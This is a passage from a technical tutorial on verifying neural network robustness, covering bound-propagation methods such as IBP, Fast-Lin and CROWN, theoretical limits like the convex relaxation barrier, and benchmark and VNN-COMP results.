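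IBP gets Q₁ exactly right, even though it is the crudest of the three methods. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains that IBP is CROWN with every bounding line horizontal, and that CROWN's usual lower line is not always tighter than the horizontal one. The paper uses this to explain why CROWN gives looser bounds than IBP on networks trained to have tight IBP bounds. It proposes using only lines that are never worse than the horizontal ones, which guarantees that CROWN's bounds are never looser than IBP's. For an unstable ReLU this leaves only a = 0, since any positive slope takes the lower line below zero. In the example, a = 0 on both neurons gives 0 and −1.5, the same as IBP. According to the paper, however, CROWN's area rule has given tighter bounds in experiments on normally trained networks.

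All of these bounds are valid, so a user can compute several and keep the highest for each output. Here that gives 0 for Q₁ and −1.25 for Q₂.

### Bounding the difference between the actions

To show that action 1 has the higher Q-value in every possible state, one bounds Q₁ − Q₂ as a single output. The two copies of h₁ cancel:

Q₁ − Q₂ = 2h₂ + 0.5

CROWN replaces h₂ with its lower line, 0, and obtains 0.5. This is the true minimum, and because it is positive, it proves the claim. Fast-Lin replaces h₂ with 0.25(s − 1), which turns the bound into 0.5s, with a minimum of −1. Fast-Lin therefore can't certify a comparison that holds by a margin of 0.5. (IBP also gets 0.5, provided it merges the subtraction into the last layer.)

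Cancelling h₁ makes the bound much tighter. CROWN's separate upper bound on Q₂ is 2.5, and subtracting it from the lower bound of −1 on Q₁ gives a lower bound of only −3.5 on Q₁ − Q₂.

The bounds on Q₁ − Q₂ also show how parallel lines reduce computation. Fast-Lin's lower and upper bounds are 0.5s and 0.5s + 1.5, so it can compute the coefficient of s once and use it for both. CROWN's bounds are 0.5 and 0.5s + 1.5, so it cannot reuse the upper bound's coefficient for the lower bound.

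### Tangents and chords for tanh and sigmoid

Tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped functions. They curve upwards for negative y and downwards for positive y. Where a function curves downwards, its tangents lie above it and its chords (lines joining two points on its graph) lie below it. Where it curves upwards, the reverse holds. Zhang and colleagues turn this into rules for CROWN:

| Range of y | Upper line | Lower line |
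|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | Tangent at any point d from l to u | Chord between the two ends |
| u ≤ 0 | Chord between the two ends | Tangent at any point d from l to u |
| l < 0 < u | Line from the left end, tangent at some d ≥ 0 | Line from the right end, tangent at some d ≤ 0 |

When the range includes both signs, the point of tangency for the upper line has to satisfy

(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d)

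where σ is the activation function and σ′ its derivative. The equation has no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. If d turns out to be beyond u, CROWN uses the chord instead. The lower line follows the same procedure from the other end.

Take tanh with l = −1 and u = 3. The upper line passes through the curve's left endpoint, (−1, −0.76), and is tangent to the curve at about y = 0.46, with a slope of about 0.82. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent at about y = −0.97, with a slope of about 0.44. The upper line is exact at y = −1 but reaches 2.50 at y = 3, where tanh is just below 1. The tangent at y = 1 is also a valid upper line. It reaches only 1.60 at y = 3, but its value at y = −1 is −0.08, above the exact value of −0.76. As with the lower slope of a ReLU, the better line depends on which end of the interval matters for the output.

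Unlike an always-active ReLU, a tanh or sigmoid neuron is not exactly linear on any interval, so it adds some error unless its input is fixed. Zhang and colleagues report that handling these activations takes about 20% more computation than CROWN on ReLU networks. The same rules work for arctan, which has the same shape, and similar ones can cover leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus.

### Parabolas instead of lines

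When CROWN's quadratic variant computes a lower bound on an output, it can replace the lower line with a parabola for each neuron with a positive weight. It still uses the upper line for neurons with a negative weight.

One valid parabola for an unstable ReLU is y(y − l)/(u − l), which meets ReLU at l, at 0 and at u. Applied to the Q-network, it gives

Q₁ ≥ s(s + 2)/2

Q₂ ≥ (s² + 2s − 2)/4

Both expressions are smallest at s = −1, where they equal −0.5 and −0.75. These bounds are tighter than the linear bounds from Fast-Lin and CROWN on both outputs. But the parabola gives a looser lower bound on the difference Q₁ − Q₂, at −0.625 compared with 0.5 from CROWN's horizontal line. For h₂, that line matches ReLU wherever y is negative, which is three quarters of the interval, while the parabola is below zero there. The variant also needs projected gradient descent to find the minimum, though Zhang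 and colleagues found that the descent usually converges within a few iterations.

### Choosing slopes by optimisation

Instead of fixing the lower slopes by a rule, one can treat them as unknowns and search for the values that give the highest lower bound. In the example this can be done by hand. With slopes a₁ and a₂, the linear bound on Q₁ is

a₁(s + 1) + a₂(s − 1)

Its minimum over the possible states is −a₁ − 3a₂. The best choice is a₁ = a₂ = 0, which gives the true minimum, 0.

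The bound on Q₂ does not contain a₂, because h₂ has a negative weight and contributes its upper line. Collecting terms leaves

(a₁ − 0.25)s + a₁ − 1

and the minimum over the possible states is a₁ − 1 − 2|a₁ − 0.25|.

| Slope a₁ | Lower bound on Q₂ |
|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN) | −1.5 |
| 0.75 (Fast-Lin) | −1.25 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0 | −1.5 |

The best slope is 0.25, which makes the coefficient of s zero, so uncertainty in the state no longer loosens the bound. Neither method would choose this slope. It is also a poor choice for Q₁, whose best slope on the same neuron is 0, so a good slope depends on which output is being bounded as well as on the neuron's interval.

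A large network has too many slopes to work out by hand, but a program can improve them by gradient ascent. At each step, it computes how the bound changes with each slope and moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. It then sets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. For Q₁, the program can start from Fast-Lin's slopes, 0.75 and 0.25. The bound falls by 1 for each unit increase in a₁ and by 3 for each unit increase in a₂. With a step size of 0.25, the slopes become 0.5 and 0, then 0.25 and 0, then 0 and 0. The bound rises from −1.5 to −0.5, then −0.25, then 0.

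The search can stop at any step and still give a valid bound, because a·y is at most ReLU(y) for every slope a from 0 to 1. If a step for Q₂ overshoots and moves the slope from 0.25 to 0, the bound drops back to −1.5, which is looser but still valid. The program can keep the best bound it has found.

Lyu and colleagues built this kind of search into Fastened CROWN, or FROWN. Standard CROWN uses the same set of lines for a layer whichever later neuron it is bounding. FROWN can use a different set for each later neuron, as with Q₁ and Q₂ in the example. For ReLU, it keeps the usual upper line and searches over lower slopes from 0 to 1. For tanh and sigmoid, it searches over the points of tangency. In the tanh example, the upper line's point of tangency can be anywhere from 0.46 to 3, and CROWN's rule picks 0.46.

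Lyu and colleagues also show why the search has to optimize the final bound and not just how closely each line fits. They prove that replacing a line with a tighter one never loosens the final bound if all later neurons keep the same lines. Without that condition, they observed cases in which tighter lines gave looser bounds. Even then, when two valid lines have the same slope, the one closer to the function is always at least as good, so the search needs only one variable per line.

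Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, ran the search on graphics processors and computed the gradients by automatic differentiation. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this method α-CROWN, after the symbol for the slopes. In a network with several hidden layers, better slopes can also narrow the pre-activation intervals of later neurons, which lowers those neurons' upper lines. The worked example has only one hidden layer, so its intervals are already exact and better slopes can't narrow them.

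α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the LP relaxation because it adjusts the intervals along with the slopes, while the LP relaxation holds l and u fixed. With l and u fixed, even the best slopes can at best match the LP relaxation. Xu and colleagues report that the search is still one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

Optimising the slopes takes more computation, because each gradient step requires computing the bounds again, along with their gradients. Lyu and colleagues reduced this work on wide networks by optimising neurons in groups instead of one at a time, which makes the bounds somewhat looser. They also prove that the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, so gradient steps may not find the best slopes.

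Even with the best slopes, the lower bound on Q₂ is −0.75, which is 0.25 below the true minimum of −0.5. The gap comes from the upper line for h₂, which is at 0.25 when s = −1 although h₂ is zero there. Changing the lower slopes does not move this line. Branch and bound can remove the gap by splitting the problem according to the sign of s − 1. If s − 1 is negative, h₂ is exactly 0, and a₁ = 0 gives Q₂ ≥ −0.5. Otherwise h₂ is exactly s − 1, and a₁ = 1 gives Q₂ ≥ 1.5. The lower of the two results, −0.5, is the true minimum.

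The bounds in this example are exact even though both calculations use the condition on s only to fix h₂. Larger problems often need the condition itself, because requiring one neuron's input to be positive also restricts the inputs of others, which plain CROWN cannot represent. Wang and colleagues add each such condition to the linear bound with a multiplier β. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the gradient steps that tune the slopes can also tune the multipliers.

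## What theory proves about the limits of tightness

Splitting on the sign of one neuron made the bound on Q₂ exact, but a network with k unstable neurons may need up to 2ᵏ such cases, about a billion for 30 neurons. Complexity theory gives strong reason to think that no method is both exact and fast on every network, and that fast methods such as Fast-Lin and CROWN must give bounds far from the true values on some networks.

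### Exact answers and guaranteed approximations

In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the solution is an adversarial example, and checking one takes a single run of the network. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP). Robustness is the opposite question, whether no adversarial example exists. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, therefore call exact robustness coNP-hard, after the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check.

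These are worst-case results. They are compatible with fast exact verification of many particular networks, including any network that has no unstable neurons.

Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always get within a known factor of the best answer. Weng and colleagues proved a limit on how small that factor can be for verification under the ℓ1 norm. They measured an algorithm by the ratio r₀/r, where r₀ is the minimum adversarial distortion and r is the certified radius. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm keeps this ratio within (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For scale, ln n is about 6.9 for 1,000 neurons and 9.2 for 10,000, although the theorem describes growth and does not fix the ratio at any one size.

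The proof turns another hard problem, set cover, into a network. Set cover asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. With the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the smallest cover of the elements 1 to 4 uses two sets. For a collection of d sets, the network works as follows:

1. It has one input per set, and every input starts at 0. Raising an input to 1 stands for choosing that set.
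2. Two ReLUs turn each input into a signal that is negative below 1/d, zero in the middle, and positive only above 1 − 1/d.
3. For each element, the network takes the largest signal among the sets that contain it. This is positive only if someone has chosen at least one of those sets.
4. The output is the smallest of these values over all elements.

The output starts at −1/d and becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover everything. Each chosen set adds just over 1 − 1/d to the ℓ1 distance, so the smallest perturbation that makes the output positive is the size of the smallest cover, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/d. An algorithm that approximated the distortion too well would therefore approximate set cover equally well, and earlier work had shown that this is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. (The constant in front of ln n depends on how one counts neurons, because building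 the maxima and minima takes extra ReLUs.)

Fast-Lin and CROWN run in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, there are networks whose ℓ1 radius they understate by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Weng and colleagues also show that this limit applies to some slower algorithms under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which holds that a standard logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, even an algorithm that takes 2^(n^c) time, where n is the network's size and c is some small positive constant, cannot guarantee an estimate within that logarithmic factor.

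The theorem doesn't show how common such networks are, and a network that encodes a set-cover problem has little in common with one trained to recognise digits. It also doesn't extend to the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images. Under that norm, raising every input to 1 produces the same distortion as raising a single input to 1, so the distortion no longer depends on how many sets the cover needs.

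### Where the error comes from

Fast-Lin's two lines for an unstable neuron are parallel, so the vertical distance between them is the same everywhere:

u(y − l)/(u − l) − uy/(u − l) = −ul/(u − l)

If the interval from l to u has centre μ and half-width r, this distance equals (r² − μ²)/(2r). It is zero when the interval just reaches 0, where ReLU bends, and approaches r/2 as the interval widens. In the first layer, r is ε multiplied by the dual norm of the neuron's weights. In the worked example, the neuron h₁ has centre 1, and its half-width is the possible error in the state.

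| Possible error in the state | Interval for h₁'s input | Distance between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 0 |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | 0.75 |
| 4 | [−3, 5] | 1.875 |
| 8 | [−7, 9] | 3.94 |

Doubling the error from 2 to 4 multiplies the distance by 2.5, and doubling it again to 8 slightly more than doubles the distance.

From Weng and colleagues' formulas for the two bounds, one can work out how these distances add up. Fast-Lin's upper linear function for an output lies above its lower one by

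Σ |Vₖ,ᵢ| · (−uₖ,ᵢ lₖ,ᵢ)/(uₖ,ᵢ − lₖ,ᵢ)

The sum runs over the unstable neurons, and Vₖ,ᵢ is the coefficient that backward substitution gives to neuron i in layer k. For Q₁, both coefficients are 1 and both distances are 0.75, so the sum is 1.5, which matches the gap between the two functions, s + 0.5 and s + 2.

If no neuron is unstable, the sum is zero and the bounds are exact, as in the steering example. A bound can also be exact when some neurons are unstable. For example, CROWN's lower bound on Q₁ − Q₂ was exact even though h₂ was unstable.

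CROWN's upper and lower lines usually have different slopes, so the gap between them varies. For h₁, the gap falls from 1 at y = −1 to 0 at y = 3, while Fast-Lin's gap is 0.75 throughout.

Depth adds to the error because loose bounds in early layers loosen those in later ones. If a neuron's input truly ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 but earlier bounds give −0.5 to 3.5, Fast-Lin puts its lines 0.44 apart, whereas with the true range the neuron would add no error. How much of the error reaches the output depends on the coefficients Vₖ,ᵢ, so large weights in later layers amplify it and small ones reduce it.

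### The ceiling for relaxing neurons one at a time

The triangle that the LP relaxation uses for each unstable neuron lies inside the region that Fast-Lin or CROWN allows. With the same l and u, therefore,

Fast-Lin or CROWN bound ≤ LP relaxation ≤ true minimum

Q₂ shows that both inequalities can be strict. The linear program minimises h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, so it makes h₁ as small as possible and h₂ as large as possible for each state s:

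h₁ = max(0, s + 1)

h₂ = 0.25s + 0.5

The objective is then max(0, s + 1) − 0.25s − 1, which is smallest at s = −1, where it equals −0.75. The best slopes gave the same bound, which is above Fast-Lin's −1.25 and CROWN's −1.5 but below the true minimum of −0.5.

Salman and colleagues proved that the best lower bound from the dual method Dvijotham and colleagues used in 2018 equals the value of the LP relaxation. The dual method starts from the original problem, with the exact ReLU instead of a triangle. It removes the equation that ties each neuron's output to its input, adds a linear penalty for breaking that equation, and looks for the penalties that give the highest lower bound. Using the exact ReLU doesn't improve the best bound because the penalty is linear in the neuron's input and output, and a linear function has the same minimum over ReLU's graph as over the triangle around it.

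This ceiling is called the convex relaxation barrier. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh, ELU, step functions, polynomials and max pooling over non-overlapping windows. For these, the relaxation uses the convex hull of the function's graph, the smallest convex region that contains it, instead of the triangle.

The convex relaxation barrier depends on l and u, the lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input, so α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps l and u fixed. Getting the tightest bound possible with methods of this kind requires solving a linear program for every l and u as well as for the output, which can mean millions of programs for a practical network.

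Phrases such as "relaxing each neuron separately" also overstate the barrier slightly. It applies when the relaxation of a ReLU depends only on its pre-activation, a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) passes the barrier without considering interactions between neurons, by using a tighter region for each individual ReLU. Taking a neuron's several inputs into account makes this possible, as one can see from the function

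max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. This gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the maximum, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1, although the true limit is 1. But ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can never exceed 1 − x₂ on this square. Adding that inequality gives the exact limit. The inequality involves x₂ on its own, so no relaxation that depends only on the difference can include it.

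Semidefinite relaxations, which rewrite ReLU as a quadratic constraint, are also outside the barrier because they can represent interactions between neurons in a layer. But Salman and colleagues note that the LP relaxation can be tighter when a layer has a single neuron.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

Many networks compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions have at least one ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box. They considered continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. For CROWN, they analysed versions that set every lower slope to 0 or every lower slope to 1. The results for functions of one input are as follows:

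| Kind of function | IBP | CROWN with a fixed lower slope | LP relaxation | Joint relaxation of a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rises or only falls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any | No | Open | Open | Yes |

CROWN can give exact bounds for the absolute value |x| where IBP cannot. One network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so IBP reports a range of 0 to 2. CROWN with lower slopes of 0 gets a lower bound of 0, and its two upper lines, 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, add up to 1, which gives the exact upper bound. Mirman and colleagues proved that IBP cannot give exact bounds with any other network for |x| either.

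With more than one input, the advantage of CROWN and the LP relaxation disappears. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box under any relaxation that treats neurons separately. This is striking because max never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range. Reinforcement learning also uses max routinely, since the value of the better of two actions is the maximum of their Q-values.

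The result rules out only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues recount earlier work showing that any continuous function on a closed, bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within any chosen tolerance of the exact ones. The same is true of tighter methods. But such a network must be built for the purpose, while a verifier usually has to work with the network that training produced.

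### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations use inequalities that link the outputs of different neurons. In the worked example, h₁ ≥ 3h₂ holds for every state from −2 to 2. Substituting it into Q₂ gives

Q₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 ≥ 2h₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This is the true minimum, and it required no splitting. The triangles for h₁ and h₂ do not imply the inequality, because each describes only one neuron.

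With one hidden layer, a complete joint relaxation is always exact, because the output is linear in the hidden neurons. Mao and colleagues asked whether it stays exact in deeper networks, and proved that it does not. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, and a first hidden layer with two neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers jointly.

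Scaling up the output weights makes the absolute error arbitrarily large, and Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large too. Relaxing several layers together does not remove the limit. If a method jointly relaxes any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network, they can construct a network on which it fails. They do this by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the two important parts are too far apart to relax jointly. The same limit holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. They conclude that the "single-neuron" barrier is a misnomer and propose calling it the universal convex barrier.

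They also give two ways to recover exact bounds. One is to rewrite the network by adding a few layers that clip its output to its exact range. The clipping leaves the function unchanged on the given input set, but one has to know the exact range to build it, so the theorem shows what is possible and does not supply a practical algorithm. Mao and colleagues present it as a sharp contrast with the impossibility result for max(x, y). The contrast depends on the two theorems' different conditions. Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on every box, while the clipping theorem concerns a single input set chosen beforehand. If the exact range on that set is m to M, even IBP gives exact bounds for the rewritten output

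M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f(x) − m))

because the inner ReLU cuts off everything below m and the outer one everything above M.

The more practical way is to divide the input set, as branch and bound does. In the example, the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a bent, nonconvex shape, and splitting by the signs of the neurons separates it into convex pieces. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound needs no more pieces in the worst case with the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give a case where it needs exponentially fewer. Each piece takes longer to bound, though, so the total running time is not always shorter.

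### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

These theorems all concern networks that compute with real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, because the representable numbers near it are 8 apart. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If a Q-network added these three numbers to produce a Q-value, a verifier that assumed real arithmetic would prove a lower bound of 1, but the deployed program could return 0.

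Such extreme cancellation should be rare in trained networks. Rounding in a single 32-bit operation normally changes the result by less than one part in ten million, so it matters mainly when a margin is very close to zero or when someone has designed a network to exploit it. But rounding can also break an assumption that a verification method relies on. IBP evaluates an activation function only at the two ends of an interval, which is valid only if the function never decreases in between. SoftSign, a smooth activation function, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

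A well-understood way to handle rounding inside the verifier, which DeepPoly already accounts for, is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This can loosen the bounds but cannot make them wrong.

Rounding inside the deployed network is harder to handle because the guarantee has to hold for the numbers the program actually produces. One approach is to apply general software verification tools to the network's code. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, these tools scale poorly to large networks, and practitioners have instead relied on real-number models, which are unsound for the deployed program, or on testing alone.

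Researchers have also built verifiers for rounded arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses bounds on how quickly the output can change as the input changes. It cites a certifier that has been formally proved correct and a floating-point verifier based on mixed-integer programming, in which whole-number variables can record which ReLUs are active. For Fast-Lin or CROWN, a proved limit on the network's rounding error would be enough. If rounding can change a margin by at most 0.001, a correctly rounded lower bound above 0.001 also certifies the deployed program's decision.

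## How tight the bounds are on benchmark networks

The theorems do not establish how loose Fast-Lin and CROWN are on networks that people train. Weng and colleagues measured this for Fast-Lin in 2018, on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, they picked 100 random test images and one random wrong class for each image, then searched for the largest ε at which Fast-Lin could prove that the network would not assign the perturbed image to that class.

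The radii below are averages over those 100 images and use the ℓ∞ norm unless noted otherwise. For scale, one brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

### Comparison with exact answers

Weng and colleagues could compute exact radii only for small networks, because Reluplex was limited to fewer than 100 neurons on MNIST. They used two networks with 20 neurons per layer.

| Method | Kind of result | 2 layers | 3 layers |
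|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | Certified radius | 0.0309 | 0.0229 |
| LP relaxation, solved for every neuron | Certified radius | 0.0319 | 0.0246 |
| Reluplex | Exact | 0.0777 | 0.0682 |
| Attack | Perturbation that works | 0.0806 | 0.0811 |

Fast-Lin certified about 40% of the true radius on the first network and 34% on the second, and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

The second row gives the bounds from solving a linear program for every neuron, which are the tightest the triangle relaxation allows. They closed only about 2% of the gap between Fast-Lin's bounds and the exact answer on two-layer networks, and 4% on three-layer networks. So nearly all of the looseness came from treating each ReLU separately rather than from Fast-Lin's choice of parallel lines.

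This does not hold under ℓ2, where the choice of method mattered a good deal. On the two-layer network, the full linear program certified a bound of 0.918, while Fast-Lin certified only 0.628. Reluplex does not handle ℓ2, so the gap between either bound and the true value is unknown.

### Larger networks, and what CROWN gained

On networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, computing exact answers or solving a linear program (LP) for every neuron was infeasible. Weng and colleagues could still run a less computationally demanding LP method on the two smallest networks. Fast-Lin's radius was about 9% smaller than that method's on both. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on the two-layer network and 1.1 seconds on the three-layer network, making it 133 and 47 times faster, respectively. Beyond about 4,000 neurons, neither LP method was feasible.

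Zhang and colleagues then ran CROWN on the same networks, with the same images and target classes, so one can compare the two methods directly.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Fast-Lin | CROWN | CROWN's gain | Attack | Attack ÷ best certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | – | – | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 | 5.8 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 0.130 | 13 |
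| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.00170 | – | – | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 27% | 0.0187 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 0.0218 | 13 |

On average over these images, CROWN's adaptive slopes gave tighter bounds than Fast-Lin on every network where both methods ran, and the improvement was somewhat larger on the deeper networks. CROWN can still be looser on a particular output, as the worked example showed. It took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin to compute its bounds.

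The 26% gain was small compared with the gap that remained. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average radius was 0.00169, less than half a brightness step. The smallest possible change to a stored 8-bit image is one full step, so a certificate of that size doesn't cover any change that could be made to such an image.

The last column also rises with depth on the MNIST networks, from 4 to 13, while the attack's perturbation stays roughly the same size. Loose intervals in early layers loosen those in later ones, and this effect grows with depth whatever the network's true robustness. It is a more likely explanation for the rise than deeper networks being less robust in a way that the attack fails to exploit.

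### Between the certified radius and the attack

On the four-layer MNIST network, CROWN's lower bound on the perturbation needed to move an image to the chosen class averaged about 0.01, while the attack needed about 0.13 on average. The true average minimum can be anywhere between these figures. At ε = 0.05, CROWN typically can't prove that the network is robust and the attack typically can't find a counterexample, so whether the network is robust at that size remains unknown.

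The toy networks suggest that the exact radius is usually closer to the attack's value than to Fast-Lin's, because there the attack overshot it by only 4% and 19%, while Fast-Lin fell short by 60% or more. But the overshoot grew almost fivefold with one extra layer, so the attack may overshoot by more than 20% on a network fifty times as wide. Weng and colleagues also report CLEVER scores, which estimate the radius from sampled gradients. The score for the four-layer network is 0.079, but it carries no guarantee, and on the toy networks CLEVER scores were a little over half the exact value.

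The same ambiguity affects comparisons between networks. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify an average radius of 0.0258 on a three-layer ReLU network and 0.0118 on a network of the same size with tanh neurons. The smaller radius could mean that the tanh network is more fragile or only that it is harder to bound.

All of these radii are a little larger than a full certificate would give, because they were computed for random target classes. A full certificate covers every rival class, and the one with the second-highest score is often the hardest to rule out. When Weng and colleagues used that class as the target, Fast-Lin's radius fell by 17% on the three-layer MNIST network and 13% on the four-layer one.

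### How much an exact linear program adds

In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested whether solving the LP relaxation exactly would close the gap between projected gradient attacks and the existing fast verifiers on networks of practical size. Weng and colleagues had found this computation infeasible. Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for the hidden neurons' intervals as well as for the outputs, on MNIST and CIFAR networks trained with ordinary and robust methods. The computation took more than 22 CPU-years, and the exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap.

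The experiment shows that the convex relaxation barrier matters in practice. The theorem establishes only that the barrier exists, and Fast-Lin and CROWN could have fallen far short of it. On these networks they came close enough that a calculation requiring far more compute improved the bounds only slightly. The attack may account for part of the remaining gap, but the exact radii for the toy networks suggest that the relaxation is the main cause.

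### Splitting cases and adding cuts

Optimising the slopes, as α-CROWN does, raises the bounds with a moderate amount of extra computation, but most of the progress since 2019 has come from methods that go beyond the single-neuron relaxation. The main one is branch and bound, which splits on the signs of unstable neurons, as the worked example did for Q₂. The verifier discards every case in which the margin has a positive lower bound and splits the others again, until no cases remain or a search within one finds a real counterexample.

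Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear in each case and the bounds can be exact. Given unlimited time and ignoring rounding, branch and bound therefore decides every instance. It finishes in reasonable time only if the bounds settle most cases after a few splits, so tighter bounds save work at every step.

The earlier Q-network shows how β-CROWN uses the condition that each split adds. Suppose we want a lower bound on Q₁ in the case where s − 1 is at least zero. Then h₂ equals s − 1, and CROWN's lower line for h₁ is s + 1, which gives

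Q₁ ≥ 2s

Plain CROWN minimises this over the full range from −2 to 2 and gets −4, even though s is at least 1 in this case. Because s − 1 is not negative here, subtracting a multiple of it can only lower the right-hand side. The bound therefore remains valid for every β of zero or more:

Q₁ ≥ 2s − β(s − 1)

| β | Right-hand side | Minimum for s from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2s | −4 |
| 1 | s + 1 | −1 |
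| 2 | 2 | 2 |

With β = 2, the bound equals the true minimum for this case. With only one input, shortening the range of s would have been simpler. But in an image classifier, the condition cuts at an angle through a perturbation set with thousands of dimensions, and the closed form for the minimum no longer applies to the remaining part. The multiplier moves the condition into the linear function, so the closed form applies again.

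A cutting plane is an inequality that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation doesn't. One example is h₁ ≥ 3h₂, which gave the exact minimum of Q₂ without a split. GCP-CROWN, another component of α,β-CROWN, brings such inequalities into bound propagation with multipliers of their own. For Q₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, subtracting γ(h₁ − 3h₂) with γ = 1/3 gives

Q₂ ≥ (2/3)h₁ − 0.5

The −h₂ has disappeared, and with it the need for an upper line. The lower line 0 for h₁ then gives −0.5 again.

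Useful cuts are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons. BICCOS, a later addition, infers them from branch and bound. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample has a certain combination of active and inactive neurons, it can add an inequality that excludes this combination everywhere else in the search.

α,β-CROWN combines all of these and bounds the cases on a graphics processor. According to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, it also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with α-CROWN supplying tight intervals for the hidden neurons.

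### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 6 extended benchmarks with 245 instances. In both years, the best tools combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

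The table gives results for the regular track in 2026. "Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample.

| Tool | Place | Proved | Refuted | Share solved | Wrong, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

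SuperSimple is the most informative entry for judging CROWN. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Finding counterexamples is thus fairly easy with simple tools, but most of the proofs needed more than a single pass of linear bounds, even with optimised slopes.

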